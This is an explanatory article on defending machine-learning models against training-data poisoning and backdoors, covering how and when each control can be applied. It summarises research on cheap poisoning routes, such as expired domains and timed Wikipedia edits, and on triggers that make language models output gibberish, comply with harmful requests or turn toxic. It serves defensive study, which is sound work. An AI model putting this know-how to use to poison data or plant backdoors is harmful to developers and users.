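# AI security controls that must be applied during model training

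## How models are trained and how attackers exploit training

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An attacker who can change those examples can change what the model later does, and may not need to touch the model itself. Developers can defend against this by removing suspect data, distorting the training data, adding deliberately difficult examples, or training in a way that limits the influence of any one example. They must apply these measures, called training-time controls, before or during training.

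### Training as many small corrections

A model contains many adjustable values called parameters, or weights. For example, a model that classifies photographs of road signs uses its parameters to calculate a probability for each type of sign, and its answer is the type with the highest probability. The developer trains the model on photographs for which the correct answer is already known. A formula called the loss function measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The training algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process with the next small batch of photographs.

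Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early study of tampered models, write the aim of all this as

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here $F_\Theta$ is the model with parameters $\Theta$, $x_i$ is one of the $S$ training examples, $z_i$ is its correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Training aims to find the parameters that give the smallest total loss over the training set. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the algorithm approaches a solution in steps of the form $\Theta \leftarrow \Theta - \eta \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}$, where the gradient $\nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}$ points towards higher loss and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. Neither formula distinguishes an honest example from a planted one, so both kinds affect the parameters in the same way.

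A language model learns by the same procedure. Its examples are stretches of text, and the right answer at each point is the next token (a word or part of a word), so nobody has to label the examples.

Developers build modern models in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, they first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, they train the model on an enormous, general dataset for weeks or months. They then fine-tune it on smaller datasets chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions politely or reading radiological images. Developers often call this stage "post-training", which is confusing because the parameters are still changing. The last stage is deployment, when people use the model, usually inside a larger product with a chat window and filters. From then on, the parameters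 normally stay fixed.

Most companies keep their training details secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published the full recipe and data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material and another 50 to 100 billion to get the model used to long documents. The team then fine-tuned the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the fine-tuning data for the whole family at 45 billion tokens, so pretraining used roughly 130 times as much. Both amounts are far more than people can check by hand.

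### The route of one training sample

Suppose a hobbyist posts a photograph of a stop sign on a public website, and the photograph ends up in the training set of a sign-reading model. Quite a few people could interfere with the photograph before it reaches the training set.

Whoever runs a website that supplies training pictures can swap them, and any outsider can post more pictures of their own. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a picture can change even after somebody has compiled the list, and the developer downloads whatever is there on the day. *Development-time threats*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues software-security guidance, gives the image collection LAION-400M as an example.

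Next the photograph may pass through suppliers. One company might assemble the dataset and another attach the label "stop". Either could alter the picture or the label, or employ somebody who does. Language models are vulnerable in the same way, because developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate such a contractor. They add that researchers know much less about how feasible this is in practice than about how feasible it is to tamper with the public web.

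The photograph is then sent to the developer and stored. An outsider can change it by intercepting the transfer or breaking into the database, and an insider with ordinary access rights can change it without breaking in. Next, the developer's software filters, deduplicates and mixes the data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and built a training mix of about 6 trillion, leaving out some documents and repeating others that scored well for quality. An insider who edits the code for this step can affect every sample at once. A planted document that scores well might also enter training more than once.

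Finally, the training algorithm uses the photograph to adjust the model's parameters slightly. The finished parameters combine the adjustments from all the samples, with no record of which sample changed which parameter. Someone with access at this point could ignore the photograph and change the training code or the parameters directly. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies direct control of the parameters as a separate attack called model poisoning.

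Some systems keep learning from user input after deployment, so users can tamper with their training data. OWASP describes fake accounts that post glowing reviews of a product so that a recommender trained on those reviews promotes it.

### Sabotage and backdoors

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data to change a model's behaviour. OWASP divides it into two kinds based on when the damage appears.

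Sabotage makes a model give bad results on ordinary inputs. NIST describes a 2008 attack in which researchers gave a spam filter training messages that were marked as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate mail.

A backdoor makes a model give bad results when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a small patch in an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves as it should.

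Ordinary testing detects sabotage but misses backdoors. A developer or buyer tests a model on examples held back from training and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. Sabotage makes the model less accurate on the kind of input that the test set contains, so the score drops, although by then the developer has already paid for the training. A backdoor causes errors only on inputs with the trigger, and the test set has none of those unless the tester knows what the trigger is.

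Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. When they trained networks to misclassify one digit as another if the single pixel was present, the error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a normally trained network, and in some cases it was lower. In another version, they trained the network to classify each marked digit as the next one up, and it did so for more than 99% of marked images. A tester who didn't already know the trigger would have had to guess which of a practically unlimited number of possible marks to try.

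Inspecting a model cannot replace testing it because, as OWASP notes, there is no code to review and people cannot interpret the parameters by reading them. But Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can fail to detect backdoors in language models. In their experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

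NIST distinguishes backdoors from "targeted" poisoning, in which the attacker makes the model answer incorrectly on a few chosen inputs without adding a trigger to them. OWASP uses the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters little to a tester, because a test set is about as unlikely to include the attacker's chosen inputs as it is to include a secret trigger.

Inspecting the training data might have exposed the poisoning in the digit experiments, because the planted images carried wrong labels and a person would notice a 1 labelled as a 5. Clean-label poisoning leaves no wrong labels to notice, because the attacker changes only the input, and the label is the one a careful labeller would give it. NIST explains how this happens in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to the platforms that collect suspicious software but antivirus tools assign the labels, so an attacker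 controls the file but not its label. Clean-label attacks typically need more planted samples than attacks with false labels, but they pass any check that only tests whether the labels are right.

### Two stickers on a stop sign

Poisoning happens before the model is finished. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the finished model unchanged and manipulates an input so that the model gives a wrong output. An input that has been slightly and deliberately changed for this purpose is called an adversarial example. In 2017, researchers published an example of each attack that used a sticker on a stop sign.

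Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained two sign classifiers, with accuracies of 91% and 95.7%. Then, with full knowledge of the model, they computed a pattern of black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, that would make it misclassify a stop sign from many distances and angles. On a real stop sign, the stickers made one of the classifiers give the chosen wrong answer in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The attack exploited a weakness in a model whose training data nobody had tampered with.

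Gu and colleagues added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to a model's training set and labelled them "speed limit". The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A network trained without the altered pictures still recognised 81.3% of the marked stop signs, compared with 87.8% of unmarked ones.

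Eykholt and colleagues designed stickers to fool an existing model, whereas Gu and colleagues trained a model to respond to a sticker they had chosen. Poisoning therefore gives the attacker more choice of mark. A picture of a bomb or a flower worked at least as well as the yellow square, because any mark works if the model has learned to respond to it. But the poisoner needs access to both the training data and the sign, while the evader needs only access to the sign and enough knowledge of the model (or a similar one) to compute the pattern. The two attacks also need different defences, since removing every poisoned picture from the training set stops the poisoning attack but does not prevent evasion.

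### Measuring an attack

Two measures describe the result of such an attack. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unmanipulated inputs, and attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. For the yellow square, clean accuracy was 89.3% (compared with 90.0% for the honest network) and the attack success rate was 90.3%. Souly and colleagues adapt both measures to a language model with a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. Clean accuracy is then the share of outputs that stay in English when the trigger is absent, and attack success rate is the share that switch to German when it is present.

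An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to have both high accuracy on clean inputs and a high attack success rate. A defender wants to lower the attack success rate without losing much accuracy. Judging a defence requires both measures, because a sign-recognition model that can no longer read signs at all would also have a very low attack success rate.

It also matters what counts as an attempt. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published evasion attacks on four commercial car models, using stickers meant to make a sign disappear from the car's view. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked reliably, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported 51.6% on average. Part of the explanation seems to be that these cars remember a sign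 once they have detected it, until they have passed it, so that the sticker has to fool the camera at every moment that counts. Once the researchers allowed for this memory in their calculations, some attacks with success rates of about 50% to 90% by the older measures fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model completely. The stop-sign results of 2017 are therefore best read as findings about image classifiers and not as a forecast of what a car will do. (The tests on cars covered evasion only, so they leave open how a poisoned model would fare on the road.)

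### Model makers and deployers

A model maker is the organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, whether or not it did any of the training. A company that trains a model for its own use is both. OWASP's *Input threats* makes a similar distinction between a "provider" and a deployer.

NIST observes that with generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build applications. OWASP gives the example of a model that somebody fine-tuned on data from one source, starting from another vendor's base model. That vendor claims to have trained the base model on data from two further sources, one of them labelled by yet another company. A later developer usually has no way to check such a claim.

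A deployer that fine-tunes a downloaded model becomes one of its makers and inherits whatever the earlier makers left in it. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layers of their backdoored American traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model retrained from a clean original, so it would have passed any normal test. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the clean model's was 70.2%. The second maker in this experiment used only clean data and could not have cleaned the first maker's data, which it never saw, so makers and deployers have to agree on who applies which control.

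## What makes a control possible only during training

The OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* is the front page of an open catalogue of threats to AI systems and controls against them. Rob van der Veer, who works on security standards, founded the project in 2022. More than 170 selected experts write it and others can propose edits, so the entries keep changing.

According to the OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats*, developers can add training data to outnumber poisoned samples, or distort the data to break triggers, only during training. They also cannot apply data quality control, which includes finding and removing poisoned samples, after training. But they can apply the "poison robust model" control to a finished model, even one they got from someone else, mainly by deleting parts of the network and retraining it on clean data.

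### The labels in the catalogue

Each control has a label, such as "development-time AI engineer control - pre-training", that gives the phase and then the kind of expert who does the work. "Development-time" covers building the model, including getting data and models from outside, and "runtime" covers the period of use. AI engineers change the data or the model, whereas information-security staff do more familiar jobs, such as encrypting the training database and restricting access to it. Some poisoning controls also have a tag at the end of the label. The tag is "pre-training" for adding data, data quality control, distortion and adversarial training, and "post-training" for "poison robust model".

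In these labels, "pre-training" means before or during the training of whatever model the developer is working on, not the pretraining stage of a language model. For example, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded language model on 10,000 customer emails can still apply a pre-training check to its data, even though the model's pretraining stage is over. The emails are training data, and the company can check them before it starts fine-tuning.

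The contributors use these words inconsistently. They write that distortion cannot help "an already pre-trained model", meaning any trained model. On the same page, "post-training shaping" includes human feedback and reward functions, which developers use to train a language model further.

Controls differ in how they affect a model's parameters. A training-time control acts while the model is learning them and cannot be added once the model is finished. A post-training control changes the parameters after the model has learned them. A runtime control leaves them unchanged and acts on inputs, outputs or access.

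### Defences before, during and after training

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that handle images or sound as well as text, divides poisoning defences into three groups. "Pretraining" defences detect and remove suspicious samples from the training set. Training-time defences select reliable samples or weaken the effect of poisoned ones while the algorithm adjusts the parameters, and they need full knowledge of the model. Post-training defences detect poisoned models, identify poisoned inputs or make a poisoned model behave normally, and they need full knowledge of the model and a small set of clean data.

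OWASP's "pre-training" tag covers both the defences that Li and colleagues place before training and those they place during it. Separating the two is useful because they require different access. An open textbook from eCampusOntario explains that removing bad samples requires access to the training data, and sometimes a clean validation set, but no change to the learning algorithm. Weakening their effect during training requires control over the algorithm. A company that sends its data to a hosting provider for fine-tuning can therefore remove bad samples itself, but has to ask the provider to weaken their effect during training.

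The survey's last group of defences is less helpful for judging when a control must be applied. A program that checks incoming images for triggers has to run whenever somebody uses the model, and it can leave the parameters unchanged, so it is better described as a runtime control. Li and colleagues also use "pretraining" in two senses. In their division of defences it means before training, but their later phrase "pretraining priors" refers to what a language model learned in its first stage of training.

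### A test for whether a control has to come first

Both schemes describe when people usually apply a control. To find out whether they have to apply it then, we can ask what the control needs:

- Does it need the original training data?
- Does it need the ability to run training?
- Does it need a model that has not yet learned the harmful pattern?

A control is strictly limited to training only if it needs a model that has not yet learned the pattern. The other requirements concern access, which may be expensive or impossible to negotiate but is not ruled out just because training has ended. For example, a supplier can share its data, and a deployer with the parameters can rent computers to train on.

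The mathematics of training shows why learning is hard to undo. If the algorithm takes $T$ steps from the starting parameters $\Theta_0$, the finished parameters are

$$\Theta_T = \Theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}_t(\Theta_{t-1})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss on the batch of examples at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the step length. Suppose that batch 500 contains a stop sign with a yellow square and the false label "speed limit". The picture changes the gradient at step 500. It also changes every later gradient, because the algorithm calculates each one from the parameters that the earlier steps produced.

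Deleting the picture from the dataset after training has no effect on $\Theta_T$. Subtracting the picture's gradient from the finished parameters would not remove its influence on steps 501 onwards. A developer that still has the data can delete the picture and repeat the whole training run, but this produces a new model, for which the deletion is a training-time control. If the developer saved a copy of the parameters before step 500, it can restart training from that copy.

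Removing poisoned samples and distorting them both work by preventing the model from learning something, so neither works on a finished model that has already learned it.

### Further training of a finished model

Suppose a deployer downloads a sign-reading model that already has the yellow-square backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean photographs. The deployer needs the model's parameters, some clean data and the ability to run training, but not the original dataset or a model without the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data is therefore a post-training control.

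The OWASP AI Exchange calls later fine-tuning on clean data a variation on adding training data, but the two work differently. In the original training, clean and poisoned photographs affect the parameters together, and a large enough majority of clean ones may prevent the backdoor from forming. In later fine-tuning, the model may already classify the clean photographs correctly, so the loss is low and the gradients are small. None of the photographs shows the trigger, so fine-tuning may barely change the model's response to it. In the Swedish traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the trigger still lowered accuracy after they had retrained the last layers on clean signs. Stronger repair methods deliberately make the model forget more.

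Whether a training-time control is still possible depends on whether the model has already learned from the data in question. A deployer that fine-tunes a model can filter or distort its own photographs before training on them, but it is too late to filter the data the original maker used. If a product keeps learning from its users, the operator has to check each new set of data before the next update.

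The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes planted backdoors from the natural weaknesses that other evasion attacks exploit. A natural weakness involves no planted pattern to keep out of the model, so under the test, adversarial training is not limited to the original training run. It can also take the form of adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on adversarial examples paired with the correct answers.

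Adversarial training requires the ability to run training. MinnaLearn's *Technical solutions to mitigate attacks*, a page from an online course, explains that developers cannot simply add one set of adversarial examples to a clean dataset, but must generate different versions over successive passes through the data as the model changes. A deployer with the parameters, suitable data and enough computing power can do this, but the customer of a hosted model depends on the supplier. Experiments are needed to establish whether adversarial training protects as well when it is applied late.

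Distillation is a harder case because it involves two models. The developer trains a new "student" model to reproduce the outputs of an existing "teacher". The OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* describes a version in which the student copies softened outputs, meaning probabilities spread over the possible answers. This is meant to make the student less sensitive to small changes in the input.

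A student model that starts from fresh parameters does not begin with any backdoor the teacher has learned. If the deployer distills using only inputs without the trigger, the student is never trained on the teacher's response to the trigger and may not pick up the backdoor. This makes distillation worth trying, but success is not guaranteed, and researchers have raised concerns about how well defensive distillation works.

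Distillation is a control applied while training the student model, but a deployer can also use it to respond to a suspect finished model. The OWASP AI Exchange lists it among the controls that remain available to somebody who obtains a model. The deployer becomes the maker of the student, and needs inputs to run through the teacher, the teacher's outputs and the ability to train, but not the original dataset.

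### Distorting training data and distorting inputs

The catalogue lists adding noise, smoothing and JPEG compression as treatments both for training data and for inputs to a model in use, and describes the two uses as essentially the same idea. The operations are the same, but they affect a backdoor differently in each case.

A developer who distorts the stop-sign photographs before training is trying to stop the model from learning to connect the yellow square with "speed limit". If this works, the finished model has no backdoor and can safely process undistorted pictures of marked signs. A deployer who receives a model with the backdoor can only distort the camera's images. The connection is still in the model's parameters, so the deployer has to hide the square in every frame. The backdoor still works if the distortion is too weak in some frames, or if somebody runs a copy of the model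 without distorting its input.

Runtime distortion can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, since the deployer does not know which inputs contain a trigger. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests running the model on both the original input and one or more distorted versions. If the results differ strongly, the deployer uses the result for the distorted input and can raise an alarm. Otherwise, the deployer uses the result for the original. This preserves more accuracy but requires running the model at least twice for each input.

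The entry on runtime distortion recommends random transformations because, if every sample gets the same one, "the model might still learn the malicious pattern". This advice makes sense only for distorting training data, since a model with fixed parameters does not learn from its inputs in this way.

The same entry describes a defence called Random Transformations, which applies a random selection of changes to each input. This may lower accuracy on ordinary data, so the developer needs to retrain the model with the transformations in place. A customer of a hosted model can transform its own inputs but cannot retrain the model, so it may have to accept the lower accuracy.

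"Data distortion" can also refer to a privacy measure. The SANS Institute's *Critical AI Security Guidelines* use the term for changing inputs to hide sensitive details while keeping the inputs useful to the model. Blacking out a customer's name, for instance, can leave a trigger elsewhere in the text intact.

### Documents retrieved at runtime

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer. For example, when an employee asks a company chatbot about holiday rules, software searches the company's files and adds the relevant passages to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The OWASP AI Exchange describes it as "in-context learning" because the model receives new information with the question. But the model does not train on the files, so its parameters stay the same.

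An attacker who can edit the files can still change the answers, so the contributors advise companies to treat the collection as rigorously as training data by restricting access, keeping old versions and recording where each document came from. The entry on data quality control covers checks before a document enters a prompt as well as checks before training.

Checks on training data and on retrieved documents can use the same software, but they have different deadlines. A planted document in a retrieval system affects new answers only while the system can retrieve it, so a deployer that discovers it late can still delete it. Filtering retrieved documents is therefore a runtime control, and the deployer can apply it even when a supplier hosts the model. The deployer also has to delete the searchable passages made from the document and any saved answers based on it, because removing the source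 document does not automatically remove them. If the deployer later fine-tunes a model on the same files, it has to find the planted document before that training starts.

### Where the catalogue is untidy

The entry on distorting training data gives six examples, and none of them adds noise to training data or smooths it.

STRIP inspects inputs to a trained model. It makes several randomly altered versions of an input and compares the model's predictions. For an ordinary input, the predictions vary as the alterations obscure the picture, but a trigger keeps forcing the same prediction. STRIP therefore treats unusually low variation, measured as low entropy, as a warning sign. It needs no training data from the model maker, so it is a runtime control.

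With TRIM, the developer repeatedly trains a model while excluding the data points that contribute disproportionately to the loss, since these may be poisoned. TRIM can be applied only during training, but it doesn't distort the remaining samples.

The other examples are just as mixed. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a score developers use to find and remove unusual samples. Bagging trains several models on different subsets of the data and combines their predictions. Null labelling trains the model to reject adversarial examples by giving them an empty label. Defense-GAN alters images, but it does so to clean adversarial inputs. The OWASP AI Exchange also cites Defense-GAN and local intrinsic dimensionality under runtime detection of evasion attacks.

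The contributors took STRIP, TRIM and bagging from an annex to *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The annex is about implementing security controls in general, which may explain why such different methods are grouped together.

Other entries have similar problems. The OWASP AI Exchange defines "poison robust model" as choosing a model type and a way of creating it, which happens before training, but tags it "post-training" and describes repairs to a finished model. It tags adversarial training "pre-training" on the page about development but not on the page about inputs.

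The catalogue gives contradictory advice on model ensembles, in which the developer trains several models on random parts of the dataset and ignores any model whose output deviates from the others. It first lists ensembles among the controls left to an organisation that obtains a finished model, then assigns the group that contains them to the supplier. A buyer without the training set cannot split it, but could compare models from different suppliers.

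A buyer who relied on the category headings might therefore think that STRIP was unavailable or that TRIM could repair a downloaded model. The test avoids both mistakes because it is based on what each method needs.

### Timing and access for each control

An organisation's access to a model and its training depends largely on how it gets the model. The OWASP AI Exchange describes three common arrangements. The customer of a hosted model controls its own application, prompts and retrieved documents, while the supplier controls the model. An organisation that runs an outside model itself also has the model files, so it can change the parameters if it has the expertise. An organisation that trains or adapts a model also controls the data and process for the training it does. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, it shares the responsibilities with the supplier. One product can combine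 all of these arrangements, so the Exchange recommends recording responsibilities separately for each component.

| Control | When it applies | Access it needs | Who has that access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing suspect training data | Before the model learns from the data | The training data, sometimes also a clean validation set | The model maker; a customer of hosted fine-tuning, for the data it supplies |
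| Adding clean data to outnumber poisoned samples | Before or during training | The training set | The model maker; a customer of hosted fine-tuning, for its own dataset |
| Distorting training data | Before or during training | The training data before the model learns from it | The model maker; a customer of hosted fine-tuning, for the data it supplies |
| Limiting the influence of samples, as in TRIM or bagging | During training | The training data and control of the training process | The model maker |
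| Adversarial training | During original training or later fine-tuning | Examples with correct answers, the parameters and the ability to train | The model maker; a deployer that has the parameters and can train |
| Fine-tuning on clean data or deleting parts of the network | After training | The parameters and clean data; for fine-tuning, the ability to train | The model maker; a deployer that has the parameters and the expertise |
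| Distillation into a new model | After the teacher's training, while the student learns | The teacher's outputs, inputs to run through it and the ability to train | The model maker; a deployer that can obtain suitable outputs and train a student |
| Ensemble made by splitting the training set | During training, with a comparison of outputs at runtime | The training set, the ability to train several models and their outputs | The model maker |
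| Distorting inputs | At runtime | Inputs before they reach the model | The deployer; the supplier of a hosted model |
| Random Transformations | During retraining and again at runtime | The parameters, training data, the ability to train and the inputs | The model maker; a deployer that has the parameters and can retrain |
| Inspecting inputs with STRIP | At runtime | Inputs, repeated use of the model and its output probabilities | The supplier of a hosted model; a deployer that can see the probabilities |
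| Filtering retrieved documents | At runtime, before a document enters a prompt | The document collection and its search index | The deployer, or the company that runs the retrieval system for it |

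## How much poisoned data an attack needs

Adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples is the easiest training-time control to apply, because the developer does not need to know which samples are poisoned. OWASP says the aim is to make the model "forget" the poisoned samples. It suggests getting some of the extra data through data augmentation, which creates small variations of samples the developer already has. It also warns that the model may forget unusual but legitimate samples too, or may overfit, fitting its training set so closely that it does worse on new inputs.

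The control relies on an argument from dilution with three premises:

1. An attacker can control only a small part of the training data.
2. Adding clean data makes that part a smaller share of the whole.
3. A smaller share of poisoned data has less effect on the model.

If all three premises hold, the largest models should be the hardest to poison, because they train on the most data. The second premise follows from arithmetic if the added data is clean. The other two are empirical, and researchers have tested them.

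### How much of the web an attacker can alter

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to get altered data into datasets that developers use. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put different pictures there. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

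They also checked whether people still downloaded such lists years after publication. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, returned an error message in place of every picture, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (Six of the datasets now come with checksums, which let a downloader detect a swapped picture.)

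An attacker can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and the copying software goes through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate, usually to within about half an hour, when the software will reach a given article, and edit it just beforehand. The edit stays in the copy even if volunteers soon undo it on the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, and a median of 8.2% for the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below those figures.

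The attacker's share of the training data is small, but a small share of a web-scale dataset can still be tens of thousands of samples. In one experiment, researchers trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene worked more than 90% of the time.

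### Poisoning a fixed share of pretraining data

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test of poisoning a language model during pretraining and then turning it into a chatbot. The researchers trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1% of them. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

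"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested four attacks that each poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards a product or a factual error whenever a user asked about it. All except the harmful-request attack measurably survived fine-tuning. The gibberish attack was the strongest. It worked on up to 100% of prompts and still survived fine-tuning when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

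One paper argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data in practice, since altering Wikipedia alone might poison just under 0.3% of the dataset the paper drew on. That estimate depends on Wikipedia's weight in the training mix and assumes the attacker can alter 6.5% of Wikipedia.

The experiment could not show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the amount, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens and 0.001% was always a million tokens. For a model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, as Olmo 3 was, the same share would be 59 million tokens. Attackers would have to produce more poison for models trained on more data only if success depends on the share.

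### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, designed their experiment to separate the two. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

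Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Training with three random seeds for each combination produced 72 models.

Success was measured by comparing the perplexity of text that a model produced with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model gives to the average token, so gibberish scores high. An increase of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor at any size.

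The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so for the 13-billion-parameter model

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same calculation for 100 documents and for the smallest model gives the following shares, in descending order:

| Model | Training data | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share of tokens | Backdoor |
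|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 100 | 0.0014% | No |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00016% | Yes |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 100 | 0.00006% | No |

The number of poisoned documents explains the outcome in all four rows. The attack failed when they made up 0.0014% of the training data and succeeded at 0.00016%, a share almost nine times smaller, so a smaller share of poisoned data does not necessarily have less effect.

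Zhang and colleagues' results fit this reading. Their gibberish attack clearly worked with a million or more poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, and Souly and colleagues' threshold lies between 168,000 and 420,000. The match is rough because the teams used different documents and Zhang and colleagues measured success after fine-tuning.

To test the backdoor that switches from English to German, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model whose developers released saved copies from many points in its training. Copies from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end each needed about four fully poisoned batches to learn the backdoor, so the clean data a copy had already trained on did not protect it.

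The researchers also varied how densely they packed the poisoned samples in the training data. The attack needed more poisoned samples at higher densities, and they suspect this is because it requires a certain number of separate parameter updates on poisoned data. This matters little for a real attack on web data, where the planted documents would probably end up far apart.

Clean data does little to weaken the attack, plausibly because none of the clean samples contains the trigger, as in later fine-tuning on clean data. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any small effect of the extra clean data.

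Increasing the clean data more than twentyfold did not stop an attack that used only 250 poisoned documents, even though OWASP recommends adding data if the poisoned examples are "small in number". Augmentation could even make the problem worse, because a developer who does not know which samples are poisoned will create variations of those too, and each variation that keeps the trigger is another poisoned sample. Collecting more text from the open web also gives an attacker more places to plant documents.

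### Poisoning a fine-tuning dataset

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so an attacker could more easily supply a large share of one. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share in fine-tuning too. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how many poisoned samples the attack needed.

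The result was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The attack that made the model switch to German passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The researchers fitted a formula to these runs:

$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{c^{\beta}}$$

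Here ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the size of the dataset, $\beta$ is the number of poisoned samples and $c$ is a fitted constant of about 0.9. Solving for $\beta$ gives the number of poisoned samples that a given success rate requires:

$$\beta \approx \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/\text{ASR})}\right)}{\ln(1/c)}$$

Because $n$ is inside two logarithms, it has very little influence. For a success rate of 80%, a dataset 100 times larger (100,000 samples instead of 1,000) raises the required number of poisoned samples by only about 17%, whatever the value of $c$. A defender would therefore have to add enormous amounts of data to benefit from dilution. The formula only summarizes the range tested, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different one.

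The number of poisoned samples an attack needs varies with the model and its training settings. When the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to 16 times its lowest setting, the number of samples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Making GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests also took more poisoned samples than making Llama do so. The team could not determine why because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method.

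In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect, African American Vernacular English, as the trigger for a backdoor. They fine-tuned small Llama models on about 4,000 ordinary examples, plus some that paired prompts in that dialect with toxic answers. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or roughly 40 examples, the smaller model's answers to prompts in the dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. People who write in the dialect would set off this backdoor without any further action by an attacker.

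### Clean data that comes after the poison

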